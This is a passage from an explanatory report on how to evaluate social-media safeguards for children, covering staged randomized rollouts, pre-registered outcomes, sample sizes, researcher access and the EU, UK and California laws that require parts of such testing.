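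Parental controls can help the families who choose them, even though use is low. A parent who sets them up on a nine-year-old's tablet can prevent a good deal of trouble. But Hales and Hawkins note that the same controls can keep a teenager in an abusive or unsupportive home from getting help.

Most time limits are easy to ignore. In TikTok's own test, a 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day, and only one in three tools against compulsive use passed Edelson's tests. A limit that locks the app, like the one required by Meta's settlement with the American states, would probably reduce use more. Researchers should measure how much of the time saved teenagers spend on other apps.

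### How to evaluate a safeguard

A company could learn much more about a change by introducing it in stages and in random order. For example, a video app that plans to turn off autoplay for under-16s could divide a country into 40 areas, put them in random order, and make the change in ten areas every two months. The areas still waiting would provide a comparison, and every child would have the safeguard within six months of the first group.

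The comparison matters because children's habits also change for other reasons. Suppose late-night use falls from 40 minutes to 30 in the first ten areas, and from 40 to 36 in the areas still waiting, because the school holidays have ended. The safeguard then accounts for about six minutes of the ten-minute fall. Using whole areas also keeps most groups of friends together, so one child's settings are less likely to affect a classmate in the comparison group.

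Before the test starts, the company should publish the outcomes it will use to judge the safeguard. If it checks 20 unrelated outcomes for a safeguard that has no effect, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. For autoplay, sensible outcomes would be sleep, use after midnight and the child's ability to stop. The researchers should also measure time on other apps, because children may switch to them, as some Instagram users did in 2020.

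Such a study would need about 1,900 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting the same effect in a vulnerable tenth of children would take about 19,000 in each group, and randomly assigning whole areas instead of individual children would raise both numbers. Universities would struggle to recruit that many, but the largest services have millions of teenage users and routinely test new features on some of them.

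Some effects also take months to appear, so the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends long-term holdout experiments, in which a company keeps a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. This is acceptable when testing a new way of asking children about their interests, but it would be wrong to withhold a feature that stops adults from messaging children, because that danger is clear enough to act on at once.

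Independent researchers need access to the company's data, with names removed, so that they can check the analysis and publish unwelcome results. They should also repeat the tests with invented accounts after every major update, because a safeguard that passes one test may still fail later. Instagram's list included features that no longer existed, and the fault that let adults message teenagers came and went within months.

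### Which laws require this?

No major law in force requires the whole procedure, though several require parts of it.

| Rule | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Yearly independent audits of the largest platforms; data access for approved researchers | Tests with simulated children |
| Guidelines on Article 28 (EU) | Regular risk reviews and measured evidence that safeguards work | Legal force |
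| Online Safety Act (UK) | Risk assessments; Ofcom can demand data, an expert's report or remote access to a system | Proof that children see less harm |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Companies must measure how recommender systems affect minors' mental health | Adoption; so far it is a proposal |
| Adam's Law (California) | Risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots | Any application to feeds |

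The EU's audits could become much more useful without a new law. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the system responds, instead of relying mainly on documents and interviews. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who only read TikTok's explanations would not have noticed that these were false. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which gives an audit firm a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

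Posos Devrani wants the British Parliament to abolish the legal protection for companies that follow Ofcom's codes, because they can qualify for it by completing a list of measures even if children see as much harmful content as before. But small companies need to know what the law expects of them, so Parliament could keep the protection for them and require the largest services to show results as well.

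California's SB 976 would have required companies to publish some of the missing figures each year: how many minors used their services, how many had a parent's consent for a personalised feed, and how many had the protective settings switched on. A federal judge blocked that requirement in December 2024, before any company had to report.
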